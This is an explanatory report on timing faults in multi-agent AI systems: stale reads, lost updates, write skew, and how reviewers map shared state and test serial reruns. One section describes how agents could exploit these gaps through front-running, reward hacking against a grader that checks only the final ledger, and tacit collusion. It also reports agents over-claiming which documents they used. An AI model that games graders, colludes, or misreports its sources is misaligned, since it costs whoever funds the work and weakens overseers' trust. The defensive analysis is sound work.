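# Exploitable inconsistencies in multi-agent AI systems with delayed state synchronization

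## How agents come to act on out-of-date information

In a multi-agent AI system, several agents work at the same time. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a file, a bank balance or a customer record. Anything that more than one agent can read or change is shared state. When one agent changes shared state, the others do not learn of the change immediately, and the time until another agent's view reflects it is the synchronization delay. An agent that makes a decision during this delay can rely on facts that are no longer true. Most of the resulting mistakes are accidents, but a few create an opening that another party can foresee or deliberately cause, and then profit from.

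Systems that run AI agents in parallel are already common. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) lists the coding products Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as examples, and reports that Kimi's version coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Most of the vocabulary for describing conflicts between agents comes from database engineers, who have dealt with simultaneous changes to the same records for decades.

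### What stays in an agent's context

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds.

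The text that the model receives each time is its context, which normally grows only at the end. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. When a setting such as the working folder changes midway, Codex adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier message as it was. Once the conversation passes a certain length, however, the software replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. That version may well still contain figures that were already out of date.

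A value that an agent has read stays in its context unchanged even after the source changes. Lyu and colleagues call such a value a fixed premise, which the agent keeps using at every later step until it rereads the source or is told of the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation as stale at a given step if it is still in the context and differs from what a fresh read of the same source would return at that step. In the paper's online shop example, an agent reads a settings file in which free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

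Liu and colleagues also tested how well models cope when a file changes after they have read it. In each of 40 question-answering tasks, the agent read a local file containing a false sentence, and the test software restored the true sentence as soon as the false text had entered the agent's context. With no help, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three got 40 out of 40 when nothing changed. A one-line alert that the file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reopened the file after the alert, and usually wrong when it did not.

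The test is deliberately harsh. The change came at the worst moment in every task, the agents had few tools, and the test software made the change that a second agent would make in a real system. The results are good evidence of what a stale value does once it is present, but not of how often one arises. The same habit appears in *STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment where conditions change while the agent is working. A dominant failure there was to keep to the old plan and repeat nearly the same tool calls without first checking what had happened.

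Out-of-date information does not always cause harm. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, measured how often a detected mismatch changed the agent's decision. The rate ranged from 0% for an agent producing independent material to 100% for one whose role was to assess. Khan also found that LangGraph and Letta, two frameworks for building agents, refresh shared state just before the model generates, which closes this particular window for staleness between agents. Nobody has yet established how common the problem is in live systems.

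### A shared budget of $1,000

Suppose agents A and B buy supplies from a shared budget of $1,000. Each checks the balance, decides what to buy, pays, and writes the remainder in a ledger. Both read $1,000 at the same moment. They then reason for 60 seconds, far longer than a typical database transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit), and each decides to spend $700.

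| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Ledger | Money really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reads $1,000 | reads $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 60 s | pays $700 | pays $700, an instant later | $1,000 | −$400 |
| 61 s | writes $300 | | $300 | −$400 |
| 62 s | | writes $300 | $300 | −$400 |

Suppose two agents share a $1,000 budget, and each spends $700 without seeing the other's purchase. Each reasons correctly from the balance it read, which covers the purchase. Both record $300 remaining, so the ledger shows $300 although they have spent $1,400. The balance doesn't reveal the overspend, because it would also be $300 if one purchase had been made and the other refused. Someone has to add up the payments to find it.

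B's $1,000 is a stale read, a value an agent still relies on after someone has changed it. Only $300 is left once A has paid, but B pays based on the old figure. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example. One agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function. The first agent's finished code calls a name that no longer exists, even though both agents did their own tasks properly.

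The ledger has also suffered a lost update, a change silently overwritten by an agent that started from an older version. A's entry recorded A's purchase. B's entry, worked out from the original $1,000, wiped it out, and the two numbers happen to be equal, so nothing looks amiss. The loss is easier to see in the example that Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, use. In their shorthand, r1 is a read by transaction 1, w2 a write by transaction 2, and x the item concerned (the marks for completion are left out here):

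`r1[x=100]  r2[x=100]  w2[x=120]  w1[x=130]`

Transaction 2 adds 20 to the balance. Transaction 1 then adds 30 to the 100 it read at the start, and the 20 disappears.

Agents working in parallel sometimes overwrite each other's work. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could split programming tasks among sub-agents, and labelled 804 instances of coordination failure. The largest group, 267 instances or 33.2% of the failures, involved shared files and environments. Uncoordinated writes alone made up 26.5% of all failures. In one run, a sub-agent replaced a file the main agent had written and built. In another, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test data, and one unknowingly continued with the other's data. A labelled failure did not always spoil the result,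 as the program with the replaced file still passed its official test.

Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, starting from an open issue in the project. LangGraph's default handling of shared state allows the same kind of fault. LangGraph stops with an error if two agents write the same entry in one step, but an update based on an older value can replace a newer one without any error.

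This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on the order or timing of actions that nobody controls. If B had started two minutes later, it would have read $300 and the agents would have stayed within budget. The outcome could differ this way even with identical instructions, models and prices.

The run lacked serializability, the guarantee that a simultaneous run ends as if the agents had acted one after another in some order. Whichever agent goes first, the other reads $300, so no order lets both read $1,000. Berenson and colleagues turn this into a mechanical check. Two actions conflict when different transactions touch the same item and at least one of them writes. For each conflict, an arrow runs from the transaction that acted earlier to the one that acted later. A read the balance before B wrote it, so an arrow runs from A to B. B also read it before A wrote it, so another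 runs from B to A. The arrows form a loop, so no order can satisfy both.

Lyu and colleagues apply the idea to agents by requiring that every read return what the agent would have seen at its place in the order, and that every item end with the value that order would have produced. The ledger's final value of $300 meets these requirements, but B's reading of $1,000 does not, so a reviewer who inspects only final values can miss the fault.

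### Write skew, where nobody overwrites anything

Write skew occurs when two changes to different items, each valid alone, together break a rule covering both. For example, the $1,000 could be split into a travel account and an equipment account of $500 each, where either may go negative as long as their total does not. A reads both balances and takes $700 from travel, leaving −$200, which the rule allows because equipment still holds $500. B read the same balances before A's withdrawal and takes $700 from equipment. Both accounts are now at −$200, so their total is −$400.

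A safeguard that looks for two agents changing the same item will not detect this problem. Berenson and colleagues use a joint bank account with the same rule to show the limits of a database setting called snapshot isolation. Under this setting, each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, and fails if another transaction has since changed an item that it also changed. This prevents lost updates but allows write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) contains a similar case, in which two transactions each change a different item and both items end at zero, against the rule. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes Amazon's database of that name, lists snapshot isolation as the only setting available and write skew as its main drawback, because write skew limits which business rules transactions can enforce.

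Lyu and colleagues recorded an anomaly similar to write skew between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, a "canary" that would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the services before the copy existed. B read the faulty version at 4.5 seconds and built its copy from it at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the copy, but A judged it to be outside the task, so the faulty copy stayed on the cluster, ready to receive traffic.

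If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up on the good version. Giving each agent its own items to write, a common precaution, would not have helped, because the agents already wrote to different items and the error came from what B had read.

### When an accident becomes an exploitable gap

An inconsistency is exploitable when someone can foresee or cause it, someone gains from it, and nothing reverses the gain. Suppose A and B buy for different departments, and B's operator can see when A begins a purchase. The operator then knows that the ledger will soon overstate the remaining balance. If B buys while the balance is overstated, its department gets $700 worth of goods that an accurate balance would not have covered. The gain is permanent if the seller refuses returns.

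If any one condition is missing, the problem is only one of bookkeeping. If B's operator can neither see nor influence A's timing, the overspend is bad luck. If the finance office cancels B's purchase the next morning, the department gains nothing. The party that gains need not be an agent or its operator, since a seller who receives both payments also benefits from the error.

The clearest evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from ordinary web applications, with people as the attackers. In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) start with a case much like the shared budget, in which two simultaneous withdrawals of $99 from a balance of $100 pay out $198. They count an application as vulnerable if simultaneous requests can produce a result that breaks a rule the application depends on and that could not occur if the requests were made one at a time. Ordinary traffic is often too light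 to trigger such a fault, but an attacker can send the extra requests needed.

In March 2014, an attacker overdrew one account after another at Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, before the balances updated. The attacker both caused the inconsistency and used it to withdraw coins. The users lost their money, and the exchange shut down. Warszawski and Bailis later examined 12 popular e-commerce applications, used by about two million websites, and found 22 vulnerabilities. Seventeen would have remained even at the strongest database isolation level, because the programmers had not grouped reads and writes correctly into transactions. Agents seem prone to the same omission, since they usually make a check and the payment that depends on it in separate tool calls, with reasoning in between.

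The evidence on agents so far concerns accidents. Nobody profited in the runs that Li and colleagues or Lyu and colleagues describe, and Khan assumes agents with no hostile intent. The argument that agents could be exploited in this way rests on the analogy with web applications, which looks close wherever agents handle money. At least the condition about reversal applies directly to agents, because Lyu and colleagues class payments and outgoing emails among the few operations that no tool can undo.

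Agents can profit from timing in several ways. Front-running is using knowledge of someone else's pending action to act first and profit. Suppose B learns that A is about to spend $700 and makes its own $700 purchase first, leaving A with $300. Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. If the grader checks only that the ledger ends above zero, an agent can get full marks for a purchase the budget could not cover. Collusion is coordination that harms others among agents that are meant to compete or act independently, and it is tacit when they have no explicit agreement. For example, A and B might each learn that buying at the same moment gets both purchases through, and keep doing it at the expense of whoever funds the budget.

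Unlike the overspend, front-running needs no false entry anywhere. Even in a perfectly serializable ledger, "B first, then A" is a legitimate order. Serializability guarantees that some order exists but doesn't determine which one, and the choice can be worth money. In blockchain research, the most a party can gain by choosing which pending transactions to include and in what order is called maximal extractable value (MEV). An operator can therefore fix every stale read in a system and still leave it exploitable by whoever decides the order.

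The person who runs or reviews such a system first maps the shared state, noting what more than one agent can read or change and how old each agent's view is by the time it acts. They then test for timing faults. Yang and colleagues point out that current benchmarks report overall success rates, which don't show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because its file was out of date. If there is a timing fault, the reviewer checks whether anyone could foresee or cause it and keep what they gain. The choice of remedy depends on the answer, because locking and its alternatives all take time or computation that a harmless inconsistency may not justify.

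## Mapping what agents share and measuring how stale their view is

The reviewer first lists every item that more than one agent can read or change, and records which agents read it, who or what changes it, and which rules connect it to other items. In the shared budget, the balance and the ledger are two items, and one rule covers both: the ledger must equal $1,000 minus all payments. The list should also show who can see or trigger each change, since only someone who can foresee or cause an inconsistency can exploit it.

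Product documentation supplies part of the list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* covers an experimental feature in which one Claude Code session leads several others, known as teammates. Such a team shares more than its code:

| Shared item | Who reads it | Who changes it | How a view goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | every agent | every agent | a teammate edits a file after another has read it |
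| Task list | lead and teammates | lead and teammates | a teammate finishes a task without marking it complete |
| Message boxes | the recipient | any other agent in the team | a correction arrives after the recipient has started work |
| Team membership file | teammates | Claude Code | a teammate joins or leaves after another has read the file |
| Permission settings | Claude Code, when an agent acts | the user | the user changes a setting after an agent has made its plan |

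Anthropic warns that the task list can lag behind the work, which leaves dependent tasks blocked. Rereading the list doesn't help because the list itself is wrong, so someone has to inspect the work. The membership file can suffer lost updates, because Claude Code overwrites any manual edits when it next updates the file.

A teammate's starting instructions belong on the list too. The lead writes them, and the teammate never sees the conversation behind them. If the lead includes a price it looked up ten minutes earlier, the teammate starts with that old price, and no record shows the teammate reading it.

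### Messages, tool lists, caches and permissions

Yang and colleagues count an agent's message box as part of the shared environment, because other agents can write to it. In one of their examples, agent A sends everyone a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it is in the recipient's mailbox file, and an agent must message each teammate separately to reach the whole team. The sender of a correction therefore knows that it is in each mailbox but not whether anyone has read it, and some recipients may still be following the old plan.

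The list of tools an agent can call may also change while the agent is working. Khan describes a "phantom tool", which an agent picks from the list and then calls even though someone removed it while the agent was reasoning. The standard theory of database conflicts has no equivalent because it covers changes to data and assumes the available operations are fixed.

Caches, which are copies saved for reuse, add a further delay. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to attach caching hints to their tool lists and to the resources that clients read, including how long a client can treat its copy as fresh. The proposal for this feature calls that period "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", because the server may change the list sooner. The proposal also lets a shared gateway serve a copy marked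 public to any user, so one outdated list could mislead many agents at once. When the server announces a change, the protocol's Python client discards only the exact entry that the announcement names.

Permissions can go stale in the same way. The user of a Claude Code team can change a teammate's permission mode after the teammate has started. Claude Code does not treat an approval relayed by another agent as the user's own. Otherwise, an agent could act on a relayed approval that the user had since withdrawn.

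### How long a reading has to stay true

The reviewer then estimates how likely each reading on the list is to go out of date before the agent acts on it. Agents are far more exposed to stale readings than ordinary programs. Yang and colleagues say reasoning takes seconds to minutes and tool calls take milliseconds, so nearly all of the time between reading and acting is spent reasoning. Khan points out that nothing holds the values fixed during that time, whereas a database would normally lock them or work from a fixed snapshot.

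Let λ be the rate at which others make relevant changes, meaning changes to something the agent has read and relies on. Let W be the time between reading and acting. The chance that at least one relevant change falls within W is:

`P = 1 − e^(−λW)`

This follows from dividing W into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about λW/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λW/n)^n. This approaches e^(−λW) as the slices get shorter, and P is 1 minus that limit.

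Suppose ten agents each make a relevant change every ten minutes. Each agent has nine peers, so λ is 9 changes per 600 seconds, or 0.015 per second.

| Time between reading and acting (W) | λW | Chance the reading is out of date (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.000075 | 0.0075% |
| 3.4 seconds | 0.051 | 5% |
| 60 seconds | 0.9 | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 4.5 | 99% |

A program that acts within 5 milliseconds of reading a value would use a stale one about once in 13,000 readings. An agent that reasons for a minute before acting would do so more than half the time. To keep the chance below 5%, the agent would have to act within about 3.4 seconds, which leaves little time for reasoning.

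W starts when someone fetches the value from its source, which may be many steps before the agent uses it. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tested software that sits between agents and the documents they share. The agents' steps took about 5.4 seconds on average, so a value carried through fifteen steps would be about 81 seconds old. At the rate above, P would be 70%. If the value comes from a cache, W also includes the age of the cached copy. For example, if an agent reasons for one minute about a tool list that was already five minutes old, W is six minutes. But if the list changes only once a day, P is only 0.4%, so slow-changing items can usually wait until later in the review.

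It is better to apply the formula to each wait in the logs and average the results than to apply it to the average wait. If half the readings wait 10 seconds and the other half wait 110, the average wait is 60 seconds and the formula gives 59%. The true share is 47%, because the longer waits can't push P above 100%.

The rate λ is easy to underestimate because agents read many items, and each item adds its own rate of change. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents search entire code repositories and list whole groups of services. If an agent has read 90 files and others change each file once every 100 minutes, the combined rate is also 0.015 per second.

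Most of those changes may not matter, though. If another agent adds a line to a log that the first agent read, the first agent's plan is probably still sound. The formula gives the chance of a harmful error only if λ excludes such changes, and they are hard to identify in advance. Measured rates also vary widely. Across three workloads, Khan found that agents finished their work on an outdated reading in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions. Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to produce extreme results, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the setup but are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

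The formula also covers only changes that happen by chance. Someone who can see when an agent starts reasoning can deliberately make a change before it acts. Slow reasoning makes this easier, since a minute is long enough for a person or another agent to react.

### Agents that make the same change at once

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate. Agents built on the same model may break this assumption, because the same instructions and files can lead them to the same next step.

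Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. While many separate tests were failing, each agent worked on a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, even though the agents had a system for claiming tasks. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler build most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent hit different bugs in the rest.

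Suppose the nine peers from the earlier example all make their changes at the same instant, once every ten minutes. An agent that reads at a random moment and acts 60 seconds later has only a 10% chance of acting on a stale view. An agent that started on the same signal as its peers will almost always act on a stale view if they finish first. The formula wrongly gives 59% for both agents because it accounts for the average rate of changes, which is still 0.015 per second, but not for their timing.

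In the S-Bus paper, Khan also says that conflicts between agents tend to come in bursts, but did not measure this. A reviewer can check for bursts by plotting the times of past changes before relying on an average rate.

### The faulty copy on the Kubernetes cluster

The Kubernetes run that Lyu and colleagues recorded shows how a map of what the agents share can reveal a fault that is invisible in each agent's own work. Agent A repaired faulty services while agent B copied one of them, geo, into a canary. A's job came from AIOpsLab, a set of operations incidents from Microsoft Research, and covered geo, profile and reservation.

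| Time | Action | Reading that goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| before 4.5 s | A lists the services and finds three to repair | |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's version, which is faulty | |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from the faulty version | A's list, which lacks the canary |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | B's reading of geo's version |

Both agents reported success, and the faulty canary triggered no alarm because it had no running instances yet. The run also looked efficient, taking 31.8 seconds compared with 50.2 when the agents worked one after the other.

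B's reading was still accurate when B used it at 6.1 seconds, and went out of date 2.1 seconds later. A check at the moment of B's write would have passed. A's list was already out of date when A made its repairs, but all three repairs were correct. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have acted the same way, because every step was right at the time.

The result matches no serial order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A's search would have found the canary as a fourth faulty service. The arrows from the earlier serializability test conflict in the same way. B must come before A because B read geo's version before A changed it, but A must come before B because A read the list of services before B added to it.

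Anthropic advises dividing work so that each teammate owns a different set of files, which does stop teammates from overwriting one another. On the cluster, the agents already wrote to separate items, but each relied on something that the other one changed:

| Shared item | Who reads it | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| geo's version | B | A |
| List of services | A | B |

A reviewer can search the map for such crossed pairs and for longer loops through three or more agents. The rule that the canary must match the live geo service also covers two items with different writers. The list of services is the easiest entry to miss, since nobody edits it directly and it changes whenever someone creates a service.

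Lyu and colleagues chose B's task to conflict with A's, so the run shows that the fault can happen but doesn't measure how often. Khan used the S-Bus software to count a related pattern. Four agents planned a data pipeline, and each wrote only its own part of the plan but read all four. With no control over simultaneous changes, 590 of 639 updates (92%) came from an agent with an outdated view of another part. The rate was similar across eight subject areas, which Khan attributes to the test's design, in which all four agents wrote at the same time.

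Khan did not check whether those outdated views made the plans worse. In a separate programming experiment where each agent again had its own document, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated all 600 results coherent, whether or not the software enforced up-to-date reads. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings with a human's. Still, a high rate of stale reads doesn't guarantee a high rate of bad results.

### What agents read and what they say they read

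The column for who reads each item is the hardest to fill in. Agents give unreliable answers when asked what they read, and much of what they use leaves no new trace in the logs.

S-Bus records every shared document that an agent fetches through it. In Khan's main workload, four GPT-4o-mini agents worked in 20 steps on tasks modelled on bugs in Python projects. Khan counted a read when an agent either fetched a document or referred to it by name in its output. S-Bus recorded only 26.1% of the 128,622 reads as fetches in the same step. In the rest, the agent named a document without fetching it again. The recorded share ranged from 16% to 49% across ten types of task. Because the count depends on exact names, it misses documents an agent used without naming and includes some it named without using.

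Keeping the log for the whole session closes most of this gap. On the same kind of workload, 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using were ones they had fetched at some point in the session. This figure depends on how accurately the agents reported which documents they used.

Khan tested such reports on a different workload, in which a single GPT-4o-mini agent listed the documents it had used at each step. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed a sample of 400 step-document pairs and judged that 32% of the claimed uses were not real. A human judge who applied the same rules to the same sample put the figure at 49%.

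Much of the disagreement is over borderline cases. The main model judge and the human both gave a clear yes or no in only 93 of the 400 cases, and agreed on 90 of those. The two language models agreed only moderately with each other. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current agents may differ in how accurately they report their sources.

Over-claiming adds false readers to the map, which mostly wastes the reviewer's time. It would be worse if an agent left out a document it had used, a possibility Khan mentions but gives no rate for. Searching the agent's text for document names can't replace the agent's own reports, since in the same test it found only 7% of the uses that the agent reported.

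Even an update with the current version number can be based on old data. In another S-Bus experiment, an agent stopped fetching the shared document after step 5 and reasoned from a copy frozen at the start, but its updates still carried the current version number. The software accepted them because it had no record of the old text the agent was using.

The map should therefore use tool logs that record what each call returned, its version and when the call happened. The software has to record the times, since Carlini found that Claude can't tell how much time has passed. The reviewer then treats every value still in an agent's context as one the agent relies on. This overcounts, but on the cluster it would have flagged A's outdated list of services. Messages and starting instructions need the same records, because they carry values from one agent to another without a new fetch. Khan notes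 a similar gap between separate S-Bus systems, where a read that crosses from one to the other appears in neither log.

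## Testing whether timing or poor judgement causes a failure

When a group of agents gets a bad result, a reviewer needs to know whether an agent acted on outdated information or misused current information. Locks and fresh reads only help an agent that would have chosen well with the right figure, not one that sees $300 in the budget and spends $700 anyway. Researchers disagree about which cause is more common, and few published experiments can distinguish them.

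### The case for blaming timing

Yang and colleagues argue in an ICML 2026 position paper that many failures others attribute to poor coordination are really stale reads, lost updates and similar faults. They limit the claim to systems where agents read or change shared state during long periods of reasoning. They accept that reasoning or planning may be the main limit when agents work on separate inputs.

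Yang and colleagues also reject "better prompting or more capable models" as the remedy, because with enough agents a conflict becomes almost certain, however good the model is. In the previous section's formula, P likewise approaches 100% as changes become more frequent, and no term represents the model's ability. But a capable model can lower the rate of changes by dividing the work so that agents rarely touch the same items.

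Much of their evidence comes from three earlier projects. MAST is a catalogue of multi-agent failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each hold part of the data needed for an answer. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) describe CAID, their system in which several agents write code together.

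| Source | Reported figure | Explanation from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 36.9%: agents misaligned with one another | stale reads and inconsistent state |
| Silo-Bench | 37.2%: an agent answers too early | nothing makes agents wait for each other |
| Silo-Bench | 29.9%: agents end with different answers | conflicting states at the same time |
| CAID | 63.3% with separate workspaces, 55.5% with a shared one, 57.2% for one agent | isolation and checks when merging |

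Yang and colleagues made the mapping in the last column themselves, and they leave rigorous testing on real workloads to future work. None of the figures comes from counting stale reads or lost updates.

### What the underlying experiments measured

In Silo-Bench, 2 to 100 agents each hold a slice of a data set, and all of them must give the same correct answer, such as the largest number in the whole set. They act in rounds, and a message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents and gave 208 instead of 114. The slices never change, so nothing it had read was out of date. It stopped collecting data too soon. Yang and colleagues may have the right remedy, since a rule that blocks answers until all the data is in would probably have prevented the error, but it would do so by no longer letting the agent decide when to answer,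 a decision it made badly.

Liu and colleagues blame "reasoning quality at the integration stage", even though three of them also wrote the position paper. In 28.6% of the runs they analysed, agents received all the data but still miscalculated, for example by submitting 619 instead of 620.

Yang and colleagues add the two Silo-Bench figures together and report a total of 67.1% of failures. However, the percentages are shares of about 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded, and adding them counts the 67 runs with both faults twice. Counting each run once gives 135 runs, or 45% of the total. Every run with conflicting answers failed, but some runs with early answers may have succeeded, so at least one of the faults appeared in between 61% and 91% of the 148 failed runs. The true share may well be higher than 67.1%, but it still measures how often the two symptoms appeared, not how often timing caused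 them.

The position paper also cites Silo-Bench's comparison with a single agent. On the hardest tasks with data for 50 agents, one GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 26.7% of the time and a team of 50 never succeeded. Yang and colleagues call such losses a concurrency penalty. But the single agent received all the data in one prompt and had no messages to send or partial results to combine, so the comparison includes every difficulty created by splitting up the work.

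CAID provides stronger evidence, because Geng and Neubig changed the workspace and kept the model and the central manager. The manager, itself an agent, divides a job among "engineer" agents. In one version, each engineer edits its own copy of the code and merges its changes after testing them. In the other, all engineers edit the same copy and the manager tells them to keep out of each other's way. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

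| Task | Separate workspaces | Shared workspace | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers (PaperBench) | 63.3% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| Writing Python libraries (Commit0-Lite) | 59.1% | 56.1% | 53.1% |

Yang and colleagues report only the first row. In the second row, even the team with a shared workspace beat a single agent. Separate workspaces helped on both tasks, by 7.8 and 3.0 points, which is reasonable evidence that agents sharing a workspace interfere with each other.

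The comparison doesn't isolate timing, since separate workspaces also add a merge step that exposes conflicts. The manager's choices also mattered. On one library, two runs with separate workspaces scored 8.7% and 34.3%. Only the manager in the higher-scoring run assigned a file that was critical for passing the tests.

Khan searched MAST's published records for agents that finished their work using a value another agent had since changed. The software could convert 600 of the 1,242 records and found no cases, which puts the rate in those 600 below about 0.6%. Few of them had an agent reading a shared item before another agent wrote to it, so the result is weak evidence about systems that do share state. But it does not support treating MAST's misalignment figure as a count of stale reads.

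### Results that depend on the model

If timing explained most failures, changing the model but not the tools should make little difference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

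Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their pull requests often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. With 80 agents, these swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but only because each agent mostly worked on its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge as CEO made little difference.

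Ability, or at least habit, clearly matters here. But the abandoned pull requests came from conflicting edits, and larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, as Yang and colleagues would expect. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by dividing up the files, a standard way to control simultaneous access. The models' judgement therefore affected how often timing faults could arise. All the games were poor, so a high merge rate did not mean a good product.

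Another Anthropic experiment largely rules out timing as an explanation, because the facts never changed and fresher data would not have helped. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

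*TeamBench* (2026), which covers 13 models, also found that teams rarely beat single agents and that the benefit of a team depended strongly on how well the model did alone. Enforcing each agent's role through permissions as well as instructions made no measurable difference to pass rates, but agents assigned to check the code tried to edit it 3.6 times as often when their roles were set by instructions alone.

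### When each user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but draw on the same resource. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. The study tested up to five models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max) in 77 scenarios across four environments. Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

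| Environment | What the users share | Opus 5, team / coordinator | Sonnet 5, team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Merge queue | one or two machines that test code before a deadline | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic | a fully booked calendar | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |
| Personal assistant | a group order or booking | about half the coordinator's rate | about half the coordinator's rate |

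The first two scores are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic score measures how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The personal assistant score measures how often the final order respected one user's particular request. Agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, the API key teams scored only 7% and 2%.

Timing was a problem for the personal assistants. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context at the time of the order in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Agents respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in their context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not. Late messages therefore explain much of the problem, but agents also ignored requests they had received.

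Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed team episodes with a guard that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. With the guard, 73.1% of these episodes succeeded for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Without any changes, 45.5% and 30.3% succeeded on a rerun, so the guard added roughly 28 and 32 percentage points. Letting only one lead agent check out was no better than rerunning the episodes unchanged.

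In the clinic, judgement mattered more than timing. Facts about some patients arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, the acting agent had every relevant fact by its last action in 57% of cases. Many of these agents booked a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. Agents then received three added instructions, which were to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Scores across the whole environment rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators, although the instructions didn't make information arrive any sooner. Missing information was a bigger problem for Sonnet 5. For only 47% of the patients its teams missed did a single agent ever have all the facts.

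The API key teams mostly failed to set priorities. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent told to maximise total value brought the Claude teams above the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. In the merge queue, teams reached 97% once they had a lead, knew the priority order and dropped the least important change.

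### Running the same agents one after another

To test whether timing caused a failure, the reviewer can rerun the task serially, with the same agents, instructions, tools and starting state, but letting each agent finish before the next one starts. This changes less than using a coordinator, which isn't a fair test of timing because it has every user's request in one context. In the example with the $1,000 budget, B would now see $300 left. If B declines to buy, the overlap caused the original overspend. If B spends $700 anyway, its judgement is at fault.

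If there are few enough agents, the reviewer should run them one at a time in every possible order. Three agents have 6 possible orders, but five have 120. If the failure disappears in every order, timing probably caused it. The faulty copy on the Kubernetes cluster fits this pattern, because either order would have left the cluster on the good version. If the failure remains in every order, the likely cause is the agents' judgement or their instructions. If it appears in only some orders, the outcome depends on the order in which the agents act, and preventing them from overlapping will not fix it.

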